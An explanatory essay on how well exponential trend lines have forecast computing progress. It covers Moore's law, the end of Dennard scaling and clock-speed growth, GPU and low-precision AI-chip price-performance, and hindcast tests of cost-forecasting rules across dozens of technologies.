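Many people explain Moore's law as a self-fulfilling prophecy, in which chip makers meet the law's predictions because each expects its competitors to. In *Exponential Laws of Computing Growth*, Denning and Lewis call this too weak to explain more than fifty years of growth, or the exponential growth of whole computer systems and their markets. The second objection is stronger, because a shared timetable could coordinate an industry for decades, but it is hard to see how a timetable for chips would have made people buy computers.

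Nordhaus's dates fit the idea of technology jumping, because the industry had a working successor to each old device years before giving that device up. Vacuum tubes remain in his data until 1961, five years after transistors first appear, and separate transistors remain until 1979, eight years after the first microprocessor.

Diminishing returns give a company a reason to look for a better technology, but the account also assumes that there is one to find. Airlines had reached diminishing returns with subsonic jets by the 1960s and had no better alternative that passengers would pay for. Mechanical calculators are a more troubling example because their makers had plenty of customers. Nordhaus estimates that manufacturers built 6,700 calculating machines in the 1890s and 780,000 in the 1910s. Such a fast-growing market must have put considerable pressure on them to make a better machine,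 yet the cost of computing barely fell.

Even if a successor to the silicon chip arrives, it may not improve at the old rate. The economist Arnold Kling (2000), in *Autoregressive Models*, made this objection after reading Kurzweil's book *The Age of Spiritual Machines*. An autoregressive model forecasts a quantity from its past values alone, without accounting for the forces behind them. Kling had used one to predict how many pages Yahoo would serve. Such a model works while those forces keep interacting as before, but economists consider it dangerous at a time of structural change. A move from silicon chips to another method would be such a change. Kling wrote that Kurzweil listed several technologies that might follow the chip but gave no reason why they should make computing cheaper at the same rate.

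Kling preferred a model of supply and demand. He retold an industry joke that Andy Grove's job at Intel was to make computers faster and Bill Gates's job at Microsoft was to use up the extra speed. If Microsoft ran out of ways to use it, Intel could no longer earn back the cost of the next generation of chips. In August 2000, Kling suspected that the industry was near this point or already there. He was too early, because computing per dollar kept growing very quickly for at least another five years. Tuomi gave a nearly opposite account of the past, in which supply had run ahead of demand for decades and buyers' needs had played little part. But like Kling, he thought the conditions behind the trend were unusual and changing.

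### Graphics processors and a slower trend

Kling's question about successors soon had a partial test. Around 2004, the makers of ordinary processors (CPUs) could no longer raise clock speeds without overheating their chips. Meanwhile, programmers began to use graphics processors (GPUs) for work other than graphics. Designers built GPUs to draw video games by performing thousands of simple calculations at the same time, which also suits the neural networks used in AI.

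Coyle and Hampton (2023), in *Twenty-first century progress in computing*, extended Nordhaus's approach to 2022. They matched CPU benchmark scores with chip prices and used Epoch AI's data for GPUs. They measured CPUs both by the time a chip takes to complete a single task and by its throughput, the number of tasks it completes in a given time. They fitted separate trends before and after 2005 and 2015. The doubling times they found for computing per dollar are as follows.

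| | 2000–2005 | 2005–2015 | 2015–2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CPU, throughput (whole numbers) | 1.2 years | 2.8 years | 5.9 years |
| CPU, single task (whole numbers) | 2.7 years | 4.8 years | 12.5 years |
| GPU (numbers with decimals; data from 2006) | – | 2.1 years | 3.7 years |

The last figure for single tasks is so uncertain that there may have been no improvement. For single tasks that involve decimals, the cost of computing on a CPU rose by about 15% a year after 2015. Coyle and Hampton suggest that demand from AI and other heavy users pushed up the price of suitable chips, and that shortages during the pandemic may have raised it further.

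These figures contradict Kurzweil's broadest claim, that "every aspect of information and information technology is growing at an exponential pace" (*The Singularity Is Near*, quoted in Luke Muehlhauser and Lila Rieber's *Exponential and non-exponential trends in information technology*). The cost of a single task did not follow an exponential trend after 2015. The figures also count against a rising growth rate, since growth slows in every row of the table.

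We can use Coyle and Hampton's trends to check a forecast made in 2006. If Nordhaus's post-war average of 45% a year had continued, a dollar would have bought about 1,300 times as much computing in 2022 as in 2006. At the faster rate since 1980, it would have bought 28,000 times as much. On Coyle and Hampton's trends, the actual gain was about 22-fold in CPU throughput and about 70-fold for GPUs. The comparison is a little unfair, because Nordhaus priced whole computers and Coyle and Hampton priced chips. (In 2005 a $218 Intel processor sat inside an $809 Dell.) But only a very large correction would make either forecast match the actual gains.

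The 70-fold figure leaves out the gain from moving to GPUs in the first place. The head of one company that simulated networks of neurons reported that its programs ran 80 times faster on an early Nvidia GPU. If that were typical, the total gain for such programs would be 80 × 70, or 5,600-fold, which falls between the two forecasts. This is only one company's experience, and it concerns speed, not cost. Still, as with the switch from steel to carbon fibre, a large part of the gain came from the change itself, and only programs that suited the new chip could benefit.

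For the economy as a whole, the doubling time depends on how much computing moved to GPUs. Coyle and Hampton had no data on this, so they tried several assumptions. The combined doubling time for 2015–2022 is about 16 years if GPUs did 5% of computing by 2022, and under four years if they did half. Charting only the best chip available amounts to assuming that everyone has moved to it.

### AI chips and low-precision arithmetic

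The venture capitalist Steve Jurvetson has kept Kurzweil's chart up to date. In his versions, the leading points pass from CPUs to GPUs and then to chips designed for neural networks. Recent additions include Nvidia's A100 and H100 and the D1, which Tesla designed for its Dojo supercomputer. Everything Intel made in the previous 13 years falls below the frontier. Jurvetson concludes that the best planning assumption is that the trend will continue for another twenty years.

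The chips he added may not amount to a change of technology, since they are all flat integrated circuits made of silicon transistors, arranged differently. Kurzweil expected three-dimensional computing to succeed flat chips, but so far it has arrived mainly in memory chips, which manufacturers now stack in layers. Tesla built the D1 for its own use, so the chip had no market price, and its place on a chart of computing per dollar has to rest on an estimate.

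Jurvetson's chart shows computing per dollar growing by a factor of 10¹⁹ over about 125 years, or the familiar doubling every two years. This is hard to reconcile with the other records. In Nordhaus's series, computing per dollar grew about a trillionfold (10¹²) from the late nineteenth century to the early 2000s. To reach 10¹⁹ by the early 2020s, it would have had to grow another ten-million-fold, doubling every ten months for twenty years. For the GPUs Coyle and Hampton studied, computing per dollar took two to four years to double. The difference must come from other sources, such as doubtful early points, the one-time gain from switching to GPUs, and a change in what counts as a calculation.

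It is easy to overlook the change in what counts as a computation. Computers store numbers in a fixed number of binary digits, or bits. Nordhaus converts each machine's performance to a 32-bit standard, and 32 bits can distinguish about 4 billion values. Jurvetson's figure for the H100 uses its 8-bit performance, and 8 bits can distinguish only 256. Numbers with fewer bits need smaller circuits and less data movement, so a chip can process many more of them. The H100 can perform roughly thirty times as many 8-bit operations per second as ordinary 32-bit ones. Part of this advantage comes from using fewer bits and part from circuits that only multiply grids of numbers. A factor of thirty is nearly five doublings, or about ten years of progress on Kurzweil's line.

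Whether an 8-bit operation is worth as much as a 32-bit one depends on the job. A neural network adds up many small products, and modest rounding errors in them usually do little harm. 8-bit operations per dollar is therefore a sensible measure for a company that runs such networks, and the gain is real. The measure would be useless for bookkeeping, because a five-digit number needs up to 17 bits. A single 8-bit operation cannot do even the sum, seven seconds' work for a clerk, that Nordhaus used to define his unit.

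Coyle and Hampton use 32-bit arithmetic for their GPU series and note that price-performance improves at about the same pace at other precisions. Moving to a narrower format brings an extra gain, but chip makers can halve 8-bit numbers only three more times before reaching a single bit. A trend line that pools formats and treats the move from 32 bits to 8 as ordinary yearly progress will be too steep once there are no more bits to remove.

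## The end of clock-speed growth around 2004

Chip makers have built integrated circuits from silicon transistors since the early 1960s, so their history shows how well extrapolation works when the basic device stays the same. For about forty years, chips gained components, speed and efficiency together, and a forecaster could treat all three as one trend. Around 2004, clock speed, the number of steps a processor takes each second, stopped growing, although chips kept gaining transistors.

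### Moore's ten-year forecast

Moore (1965) predicted in *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits* that a chip would hold 65,000 components by 1975, but he had very little data. EEJournal's *Moore's Law and the Seven Devices* identifies the five products behind his trend line, which dated from 1959 to about 1965 and had 1, 7, 18, 34 and 58 components. The first was a single transistor, so only four were integrated circuits. The number of components had doubled about once a year, and Moore extended that rate for another ten years, which meant about a thousandfold increase.

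The short-lived memory chip that Moore plotted for 1975 had about 32,000 components, half as many as he had predicted. That is an excellent result for a thousandfold extrapolation, since it means the number doubled about every 13 months instead of every 12.

Moore's forecast combined a trend line with an estimate of how far the technology was from its limit. The manufacturing tolerances of 1965 already allowed a quarter of a million components per square inch. At that density, 65,000 components would fit in a quarter of a square inch, and silicon wafers were usually at least an inch across. Chip makers still had to waste less space on wiring and produce fewer defective chips, but Moore thought this needed only engineering, not fundamental research. The best chips of 1965 had about 50 components, less than a thousandth of the number he had shown to be within reach.

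Ten years later, Moore's *Progress In Digital Integrated Electronics* (1975) revised the forecast by separating the growth into larger chips, finer lines and cleverness. Moore argued that cleverness, which had supplied 6.6 of about 16 doublings in 16 years, was nearly exhausted because the new memory chip had hardly any wasted space. The other two sources alone would have produced one doubling every 1.7 years, and he expected the doubling time to lengthen to about two years by the end of the decade. *Implications of Historical Trends in the Electrical Efficiency of Computing* (Koomey, Berard and colleagues, 2011) reports that microprocessor transistor counts doubled every 1.8 years from 1971 to 2006. Extending the 1959 to 1975 trend would have given a forecast that was far too high, and Moore's was closer because he had identified a source of growth that could not be repeated.

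### Dennard scaling

Packing more transistors onto a chip would have been of little use if they had melted it. A transistor is a switch, and each time it switches it loses some energy as heat. The power it uses is

P ∝ C × V² × f,

where C is the capacitance (how much charge it takes to change the voltage by one volt), V is the supply voltage, and f is how often the transistor switches, which depends on the clock.

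In *Design of Ion-Implanted MOSFET's with Very Small Physical Dimensions*, Dennard, Gaensslen and colleagues (1974) worked out how to shrink a transistor without creating a heat problem. Part of their method is to divide all the transistor's dimensions by a factor κ.

1. They also divide the voltage by κ. The electric field inside the transistor is voltage divided by distance, so it stays the same.
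2. The capacitance falls to 1/κ of its old value. The area is smaller by κ², but the insulating layer is also thinner by κ.
3. The transistor switches κ times faster, so the clock can run κ times faster.
4. The power per transistor changes by (1/κ) × (1/κ²) × κ, which is 1/κ².
5. The area per transistor also changes by 1/κ², so the heat from each square millimetre stays the same.

The National Research Council's *The Future of Computing Performance* (2011) gives 1.4 as a typical value of κ for one generation of chips. Each generation could therefore have twice as many transistors and a 40% faster clock without producing more heat. Transistor counts and clock speeds rose together because both gains came from shrinking the transistors.

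The rule depends on the second factor in step 4. If the voltage stays fixed, the power per transistor is multiplied by (1/κ) × 1 × κ = 1, so it doesn't change. Each generation of transistors then gives off the same heat per transistor in half the area, and after five generations a square millimetre produces 32 times as much heat. To avoid this, designers must slow the clock or leave part of the chip idle.

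The supply voltage stopped falling because transistors leak. A transistor turns on when the voltage on its control electrode passes a threshold. If the supply voltage is lowered, the threshold must also be lowered to keep the chip fast. Some current still flows below the threshold, and it falls exponentially as the control voltage decreases, at a rate that depends on temperature, not transistor size. At room temperature, cutting the current tenfold requires a drop of at least 0.06 volts, so lowering the threshold by 0.18 volts can increase leakage a thousandfold. In IEEE Spectrum's *The Multiple Lives of Moore's Law*, the chip-printing specialist Chris Mack explains that leakage became a serious problem in the early 2000s, when transistors shrank below about 100 nanometres. Engineers then had to stop making large cuts in voltage.

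Clock speeds had also been growing faster than Dennard's rule allowed, because designers had divided the work on each instruction into shorter steps so that the clock could tick faster. The National Research Council considers this the main reason that chips became hotter. Chips eventually produced about 130 watts of heat, the most that air cooling can remove. The shorter steps, like the clever packing in Moore's first line, had made the trend too steep to last.

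### What stalled and what kept growing

In June 2014 Intel announced a processor with a 4.0 GHz clock. Its clock was only marginally faster than that of a Pentium 4 from 2004, according to Semiconductor Engineering's *A Decade at the Ceiling*.

Kurzweil's 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near* includes a chart on which clock speed keeps growing exponentially until 2016. Muehlhauser and Rieber, in their survey for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, point out that he took the line for 2001–2016 from the 2002 edition of the semiconductor industry's roadmap, and that actual speeds fell well short of it. The roadmap was a reasonable source, since the companies that made the chips had drawn it up together and its projections matched the fastest processors fairly well until 2004. But even the 2006 projections had clocks reaching 20 GHz by 2012. The roadmap overestimated how fast designers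 could run a chip full of transistors without overheating it, although it was right about how fast individual transistors could switch.

Meanwhile, chip makers used their extra transistors to put several processors, or cores, on each chip. By the power formula, cutting a core's voltage and clock speed by 20% each, if the voltage can still go that low, reduces its power by about half (0.8³ ≈ 0.51). Two such cores use about the same power as one original core and can do 1.6 times as much work. But this helps only programs whose work can be divided among cores. If a tenth of a program has to run in sequence, no number of cores can make it more than ten times faster.

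Transistor counts therefore kept growing. *Neuromorphic engineering*, a 2024 paper on brain-like chips, puts the increase at almost 90 million-fold, from 2,300 transistors on the first microprocessors to 200 billion in a modern graphics processor. That is 26 doublings in about 53 years, or one every two years. Microprocessor transistor counts had doubled every 1.8 years until 2006, so growth must have slowed after that, to roughly one doubling every 2.6 years. This slightly overstates the growth per chip, because the largest graphics processors join two chips in one package.

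| Measure | Earlier doubling time | Later doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Clock speed | steady exponential growth until 2004 | almost no growth, 2004–2014 |
| Transistors per processor | 1.8 years (1971–2006) | about 2.6 years (2006–2024) |
| CPU throughput per dollar (Coyle and Hampton) | 1.2 years (2000–2005) | 2.8 years (2005–2015) |
| Capacity of a main-memory chip | 1.5 years (two decades to 1998) | 2 years from 1998; 4 years in 2006–2010 |

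The end of Dennard scaling stopped clock-speed growth and slowed other trends in computing. Muehlhauser and Rieber found that computations per dollar were still growing exponentially in the early 2010s, where their data end. Coyle and Hampton's later figures show that this growth continued, but more slowly.

Memory prices also began to fall more slowly, though not because of heat. Muehlhauser and Rieber report that the capacity per dollar of main memory grew almost perfectly exponentially for many years, then slowed around 1998, when manufacturing became harder. The price of the faster memory that processors use for their immediate work fell very quickly in the 1980s and more slowly after 1990. Hard disk prices followed an exponential trend for about thirty years, until floods in Thailand damaged several factories in October 2011. Prices then rose for a while and stayed fairly flat through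 the end of the survey's data. Some companies that had planned their own prices expecting storage to keep getting cheaper struggled to offer what they had promised.

After Dennard scaling ended, chip makers shrank transistors mainly to make them cheaper. For decades they had kept the cost of a square centimetre of finished silicon about the same. Mack estimates that in the decade before 2015 this cost rose by about 10% a year while the area of a transistor shrank by about 25% a year, so the cost of a transistor still fell by about 17% a year.

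This happened even though an important successor technology was very late. The industry had planned to switch to extreme ultraviolet light, which prints finer patterns, as early as 2004, but chip makers did not use it in large-scale production until around 2019. Until then they printed the finest layers in two or more passes with the old light, which took longer and cost more. The fifteen-year delay could have left a trend line far too high, but this workaround reduced the error.

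### Computations per kilowatt-hour

Koomey and colleagues studied energy efficiency over a much longer period. They combined Nordhaus's data on computing performance with measurements of the electricity each machine used at full load. From 1946 to 2009, the number of computations per kilowatt-hour doubled every 1.57 years.

This looked like good evidence for pooled lines. The efficiency of vacuum-tube computers doubled every 1.35 years between 1946 and 1958. Efficiency grew faster during the switch to transistors, when the best and worst machines on the market differed about a hundredfold. It grew more slowly in the era of discrete transistors. For personal computers from 1975 to 2009, the doubling time was 1.52 years, almost the same as for the whole period. Koomey and colleagues expected the improvements to continue and thought they could speed up. They cited an estimate by the physicist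 Richard Feynman that computers could in theory become 100 billion times more efficient than they were in 1985. By 2009 they had improved about 40,000-fold, which left room for another 21 doublings.

Growth in energy efficiency had already slowed. In *Our latest on energy efficiency of computing over time*, Koomey explains that he had not looked closely at the years after 2000. When he reanalysed the same data, he found that efficiency had doubled every 2.6 years in that period. At that rate, it grew about 11-fold from 2000 to 2009, whereas it would have grown about 50-fold at the earlier rate. The single trend line hid this shortfall of more than a factor of four, which is easy to miss on a chart that spans more than ten orders of magnitude, especially when computers from the same year differ by a factor of two or three. New data from the chip maker AMD, covering 2008 to 2016, also matched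 the slower rate almost exactly.

Feynman's limit did little to help forecast the next ten years because it applied to any computer that uses electrons for switching, while the limit that mattered was leakage in the transistors the industry was using. Moore's 1965 calculation had been more useful because it started from the manufacturing methods of the day.

Supercomputers slowed later than single processors. They divide their work among many processors, so they depend less on clock speed. In *Our analysis of supercomputer efficiency over time*, Koomey found that the performance of the most powerful machines doubled every year from 2002 to 2009, then every 2.3 years over the next decade.

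### Two S-curves in Intel's chips

The number of transistors on a chip can grow because the transistors shrink or because the chip gets bigger. To separate the two, Burg and Ausubel (2021), in *Moore's Law revisited through Intel chip density*, calculated transistors per square millimetre. They used the densest chip of each year from 1959 to 2013, first from Fairchild, Moore's earlier company, and then from Intel. Chip area doubled every 8.3 years. Transistors per chip doubled every 14 months in the early years and every 25 months later, while density doubled more slowly, every 17 months at first and every 33 months later.

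Burg and Ausubel then compared two descriptions of the density data. One was an exponential trend whose growth rate changes once, in the early 1970s. The other was a pair of successive S-curves, with midpoints in 1979 and 2008, each taking 9.5 years to climb from 10% to 90% of its ceiling. They used a score that rewards a close fit and penalises extra parameters, where lower is better. The two S-curves scored −40 and the exponential −26. The exponential was also too low for every year since 1999.

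A version with six S-curves did better still, at −46. In each of its waves, density grew at least tenfold in about six years and then hardly at all for at least three. If this is right, progress looks like a staircase of stacked S-curves even within a single basic technology. But six S-curves have 18 parameters and there are at most 55 yearly points to fit, so there is a risk of overfitting, which Burg and Ausubel acknowledge. The published tables also contain mistakes, with some estimated ceilings lying outside their own margins of error.

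The second of the two S-curves levels off at about 10 million transistors per square millimetre. A later chip, Nvidia's H100, released in 2022, has 80 billion transistors on 814 square millimetres, or almost 100 million per square millimetre. The curves describe Intel's chips, but the difference is too large to be explained by the change of manufacturer. The H100 does not refute Burg and Ausubel, who wrote that another wave of growth was due, but it does show that a good fit to past S-curves is little help in predicting how high the next one will go.

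### What a forecaster could have known in 2000

Dennard and colleagues published the reason for the stall in 1974, when they warned that leakage below the threshold voltage would not shrink with the transistor, although they were mainly concerned about memory chips. In June 2000 Agarwal, Keckler and Burger presented a conference paper subtitled "The end of the road for conventional microarchitectures". A forecaster who had read these papers therefore had grounds for doubting the clock-speed trend while it still held.

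There was also good reason to trust it, because the industry had already overcome one heat problem. In the early 1980s, when a 7-watt processor seemed very hot, most chips used circuits that drew power all the time. By the middle of the decade, most designers had moved to CMOS circuits, which draw power almost only when they switch. According to the National Research Council, this cut the power needed for a computation more than 30-fold. In 2000 it was reasonable to hope for another such change, but none was ready. The Council noted in 2011 that many of the devices then competing to replace CMOS would face power limits of their own, because they control electrons in a similar way.

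Predicting that transistor counts would keep growing was harder still. The Shape of Code's *Dennard scaling a necessary condition for Moore's law* (2026) argues that Moore's law needed Dennard scaling to last for decades, because chips with more and more transistors would otherwise have melted. Someone who accepted this argument in 2000 and correctly foresaw the end of Dennard scaling might have expected both trends to stop. Designers kept transistor counts growing by giving up faster clocks and keeping parts of the chip switched off. In hindsight, clock speed was the more fragile trend because it needed smaller transistors, lower voltages and enough cooling all at once, while transistor counts could keep rising as long as transistors kept shrinking and buyers accepted chips with no increase in clock speed.

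Forecasters were already using computing per dollar before clock speeds stalled. Kurzweil was defending his chart of it around 2001, and buyers naturally care about it. But he also published the clock-speed chart, and nothing in his general argument about information technology identified either trend as more likely to continue. If a forecaster draws many exponential trends and only a few hold, those few are weaker evidence for the method than if the forecaster had named them beforehand.

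At least one measure became prominent only after an older one slowed. In Electronic Design in 2016, Koomey and Sam Naffziger of AMD proposed measuring efficiency in "typical use", which includes the long periods when a computer is idle. By this measure, the efficiency of AMD's notebook processors had doubled every 1.7 years since 2008, close to the old pace. The choice is defensible, since most computers run at full speed only 1–2% of the time and laptop owners care about battery life. But much of the gain came from cutting the power that idle parts use, which cannot fall below zero. Koomey and Naffziger expected the energy used at full speed to dominate again within about a decade, returning typical-use efficiency to the slower trend.

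## Tests of trend forecasts on dozens of technologies

The trends in travel speed and clock speed are well known partly because they stopped, and the trend in computing per dollar partly because it continued. Examples remembered for how they turned out are a poor sample for judging a forecasting method. A fairer test applies the same method to many technologies, including unremarkable ones, and counts every error.

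Researchers test a forecasting rule with hindcasts. They pick a past year, fit the rule to the data up to that year, forecast the years that follow and compare the forecasts with what happened. Then they move forward a year and repeat. If each fit needs six yearly prices, a technology with twenty yearly prices yields 105 forecasts, fourteen of them one year ahead and one fourteen years ahead.

A hindcast isn't fitted to the outcomes it predicts, so it can test the defenders' claim that history is a usable guide. Some hindsight remains because researchers choose which technologies to test already knowing how they turned out.

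### Six rules and 62 technologies

Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, ran hindcasts on 62 technologies, each with 10 to 39 years of records. They measured progress by the inflation-adjusted cost of one unit, such as a kilogram of a chemical, and compared six rules for forecasting it.

| Rule | What the cost depends on |
|---|---|
| Moore's law | The date: cost falls by the same percentage every year |
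| Wright's law | Cumulative production: cost falls by the same percentage with each doubling |
| Lagged Wright's law | Cumulative production one year earlier |
| Goddard | Annual production (economies of scale) |
| Sinclair, Klepper and Cohen | Cumulative and annual production |
| Nordhaus | The date and cumulative production |

Nordhaus's rule fitted past data well but made such large and erratic forecasting errors that Nagy and colleagues left it out of the final comparison. Wright's law did best of the remaining rules, and Moore's law was close behind. Goddard's rule was worse for short forecasts, and Moore's law was somewhat worse for long ones.

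Forecast errors varied about ten times as much between technologies as between forecasting rules. Beer, sodium and aluminium were among the easiest to forecast, and their costs fell by only a few percent a year.

Errors grew with the length of the forecast. On average, the square root of the logarithmic error rose by about 0.025 a year, so the error itself grew faster and faster. For example, Nagy and colleagues used data up to 2009 to forecast the cost of electricity from household solar panels. They expected 6 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2020, with a typical error of a factor of two in either direction, and 2 cents in 2030, with a typical error of about a factor of five. These ranges reflect typical errors, so the true cost should quite often fall outside them.

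### A random walk with drift

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, went further and tried to predict the size of the errors. They worked with the logarithm of cost, y. In their simplest model, its value in year t is

yₜ = yₜ₋₁ + μ + nₜ,

where μ is the drift, or average yearly change (negative if the technology is getting cheaper), and nₜ is a random shock with an average of zero and a standard deviation of K. K is the technology's yearly volatility. Statisticians call this model a random walk with drift.

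The traditional method fits a straight line and treats each year's distance from it as temporary, while a random walk model treats shocks as permanent. If a silicon shortage makes solar panels 20% more expensive than expected this year, the random walk model raises the expected path by 20% and forecasts from the new price instead of returning to the old line. Farmer and Lafond found that the random walk model gave more accurate forecasts on average, especially over short periods.

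The forecast for τ years ahead was the latest value plus τ times the average yearly change over the previous m years. It had two sources of error.

1. New shocks will arrive. The sum of τ independent shocks, each with variance K², has variance τK².
2. The estimated drift is not exactly right. An average of m yearly changes has variance K²/m. The forecast multiplies this error by τ, which multiplies its variance by τ², giving τ²K²/m.

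One source lies in the future and the other in the past, so they are independent and their variances add up:

variance of the error = K²(τ + τ²/m).

Most of the error comes from future shocks when the forecast is shorter than the record (τ < m), and from uncertainty about the drift when it is longer.

The formula assumes that K is known, but in practice the forecaster has to estimate it from the same m changes. This multiplies the expected squared error, measured in units of the estimated volatility, by (m − 1)/(m − 3), which is 2 for m = 5 and 1.12 for m = 20. The errors then follow Student's t distribution, in which large errors are more common than in a normal distribution.

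Farmer and Lafond's full model also allows for shocks that come in runs:

yₜ − yₜ₋₁ = μ + vₜ + θvₜ₋₁.

Here each vₜ is an independent shock, and θ is the share of it that carries over into the following year. For long forecasts from long records, the carry-over multiplies the variance by about (1 + θ)²/(1 + θ²). With Farmer and Lafond's preferred value, θ = 0.63, the variance nearly doubles.

### A ten-year forecast from 5 and from 20 years of data

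Solar panels show how much extra data helps. Their price fell by about 10% a year from 1980 to 2013, with a yearly volatility of about 15% (K = 0.15). The simple formula gives the following results for a ten-year forecast.

- With 5 years of data, τ + τ²/m = 10 + 100/5 = 30, and the standard deviation is 0.15 × √30 = 0.82.
- With 20 years of data, it is 10 + 100/20 = 15, and the standard deviation is 0.15 × √15 = 0.58.

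Quadrupling the data therefore reduces the error by only 29%. Even with unlimited data, the standard deviation would still be 0.47, because past data can't predict future shocks.

The next table converts the standard deviations of logarithms into factors, which are easier to picture. A factor of 5 means that the 95% range runs from one-fifth of the central forecast to five times that forecast.

| Years of data | K known | K estimated | K estimated, correlated shocks |
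|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5.0 | 9.8 | about 19 |
| 20 | 3.1 | 3.4 | 5.1 |

If a solar panel costs $1 today, the central forecast for its price in ten years is 37 cents. With 20 years of data and correlated shocks, the range runs from 7 cents to $1.88. With 5 years of data, it runs from 2 cents to about $7, which is too wide to be of much use. This last range is rough, because the formula for correlated shocks is inaccurate for such short records. Farmer and Lafond had 33 years of data and put the chance that panels would cost more in 2030 than in 2013 at about 5%.

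Technologies that improve quickly also tend to be more volatile. The price of a transistor fell at a logarithmic rate of 50% a year, with a volatility of 24%. With that volatility and correlated shocks, a ten-year forecast from 20 years of data has a 95% range of a factor of 14 either way. But at that pace a factor of 14 is about five years' progress, whereas the factor of 5.1 for solar panels is about 16 years' progress. A forecast of when a fast-moving technology will reach a certain level can therefore be useful even if the forecast for any given year is very uncertain.

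### How well the error formula worked

Farmer and Lafond tested the model on 53 technologies. They fitted it to only the last five yearly changes each time, so that they could make as many forecasts as possible, and scored over 6,000 forecasts of up to 20 years. The errors grew with forecast length roughly as the formula predicts. But when the model assumed uncorrelated shocks, the predicted squared errors were only about half as large as the real ones. Setting θ to 0.63 made them match at almost every forecast length.

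Farmer and Lafond chose that value because it matched the errors, though. When they estimated θ from each technology's own record, the average was only about 0.25, which their statistical test rejected as too low. Something other than carried-over shocks may have made the forecasts worse, such as a change in the drift, which the model assumes is constant. Farmer and Lafond say the records are too short to tell whether the model is correctly specified. The breaks in their data contribute to the errors even though they did not model them, but they conclude that breaks in the trend are not large or common enough to make forecasting useless.

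Farmer and Lafond's forecasts improved as they used more past data, up to 16 years, the longest window they report in detail. If drifts had changed often, old data would have become misleading and a shorter window would have done better. This supports the defenders of pooled lines, although fewer than a third of the technologies had records long enough for a longer window.

Forecasts more than 11 years ahead tended to be too optimistic, with costs falling slightly less than predicted. We would expect this if some of the technologies were nearing the top of an S-curve. The evidence is thin, because few records are long enough to test such forecasts.

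### Wright's law and Moore's law

Lafond, Bailey and colleagues ran similar hindcasts with Wright's law on 51 technologies in a follow-up paper, *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017). They used actual production figures for the years being forecast, which a real forecaster would not have. Even so, Wright's law did only slightly better than Moore's law, and the two rules' errors were usually similar in size and direction.

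Wright's law turns into Moore's law when cumulative production grows exponentially. Under Wright's law, cost is proportional to x^(−w), where x is cumulative production and w is a constant. If x grows as e^(rt), cost is proportional to e^(−wrt), which is Moore's law with a yearly fall of w × r. For solar panels, w is 0.38, so cost falls by 23% with each doubling of cumulative production. Cumulative production grew at a logarithmic rate of 32% a year. Multiplying this by w gives 12% a year, the same rate at which the price fell in that dataset.

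Cumulative production also grows very smoothly, since one bad year barely changes a total that includes all earlier years. This makes it almost interchangeable with time as a predictor of cost. To tell the two rules apart, we need technologies whose production did not grow exponentially, and Nagy and colleagues had too few of them. The Second World War offers a better test, because governments suddenly ordered enormous quantities of some products. A 2020 study of military production in that war, cited in *Technological improvement rate estimates for all technologies* (Singh, Triulzi and Magee, 2020), attributed about half of the fall in costs to growing experience and half to the passage of time.

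The difference matters to governments. If production itself makes a technology cheaper, a subsidy that increases production will speed up the fall in cost, whereas under Moore's law the subsidy would not affect how fast the cost falls. Lafond and colleagues stress that the link between cost and cumulative production is well established but that its cause is not.

Wright's law is hard to apply across a change of technology. *Modeling of technological performance trends using design theory* (2016) points out that Theodore Wright, who proposed the law in 1936 after studying aircraft, considered only improvements in manufacturing a fixed design. When a new design arrives, the forecaster has to decide whether to restart the count of units produced. Suppose an industry has made a million units of an old device and now makes 100,000 a year of its successor. If both devices count, cumulative production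 takes ten years to double. If only the successor counts, it doubles in the second year and again over the following two. Since the law predicts that cost falls by a fixed percentage with each doubling, it predicts one such fall over the decade if both devices count and more than three if only the successor does.

### What counts as one technology

We can learn little from these results about changes of technology unless the data contain some. Nagy and colleagues included a record only if it used the same unit throughout and had at least ten years of cost and production figures without a gap. Most of the records follow one product, although a unit such as a watt of electrical capacity could cover several devices. For example, buyers who switched to colour televisions drop out of the record for monochrome ones. Photovoltaic panels and mirrors that concentrate sunlight have separate records,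 although both are used to generate electricity from sunlight.

About three-quarters of the 53 technologies that Farmer and Lafond tested are chemicals, such as ammonia and PVC. A factory can adopt a completely new process and still make the same molecule, so these records may well include changes in production methods. They do not include switches from one product to another, such as from steel to carbon fibre or from vacuum tubes to transistors. The transistor record is less clear-cut because, as Nagy and colleagues note, a transistor in a modern chip may perform very differently from an early one sold separately.

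DNA sequencing is the best example of a change of technology in the dataset. The record begins in 2001, and around 2008 the large sequencing centres switched to machines that read huge numbers of DNA fragments at once, after which the cost of sequencing a genome collapsed. Over the whole record, the cost fell at a logarithmic rate of 84% a year, with a volatility of 83%, the highest of any technology in the study. With the 12 yearly changes available, even the simple formula gives a ten-year range of a factor of about 2,500 either way, so one change of technology can make the error range almost too wide to be useful.

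A one-time jump can also distort the central forecast. Farmer and Lafond's estimate of the drift depends only on the first and last values in the window, so the method spreads any jump between them over the whole window and then projects it forward. Suppose a new device cuts costs sixfold in a single year. With a five-year window, a ten-year forecast would repeat that jump twice, predicting a further 36-fold fall that may never happen. With a twenty-year window, the extra fall would be about 2.4-fold. Long records therefore reduce the error from a one-time jump as well as from ordinary noise.

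Singh, Triulzi and Magee define a technology domain as a set of inventions that perform one function using one body of knowledge. They argue that performance within a domain grows exponentially at a roughly constant rate, and that S-curves seen in shorter records often reflect the troubles of a single company or disappear over the long run. But the rate differs greatly between domains. Using patent data, they estimate improvement of 1.9% a year for mechanical hair removal and 229% a year for some kinds of network software.

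If they are right, defenders are correct that growth is steady and exponential, and critics are correct in their first premise, that each technology has its own rate. But computing moved to a new body of knowledge when transistors replaced vacuum tubes, so by this definition it moved to a new domain. We cannot infer the rate in the next domain from constant rates within earlier ones alone.

### Technologies missing from the data

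Farmer and Lafond started with 66 technologies and dropped 13, including nuclear power, because their costs had not fallen by a statistically significant amount. The cost of nuclear power in the United States generally rose by a factor of two or three over the period they show, and experts' cost forecasts were about three times too low for several decades. A forecaster in the 1960s could not have known that nuclear power would be among the technologies dropped.

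Dropping these technologies does not necessarily make trend forecasts look more accurate than they are, because flat prices can be easy to forecast. Refined sugar, one of the 13, was among the best-predicted technologies in the 2013 study. But the results apply only to technologies that we already know improved.

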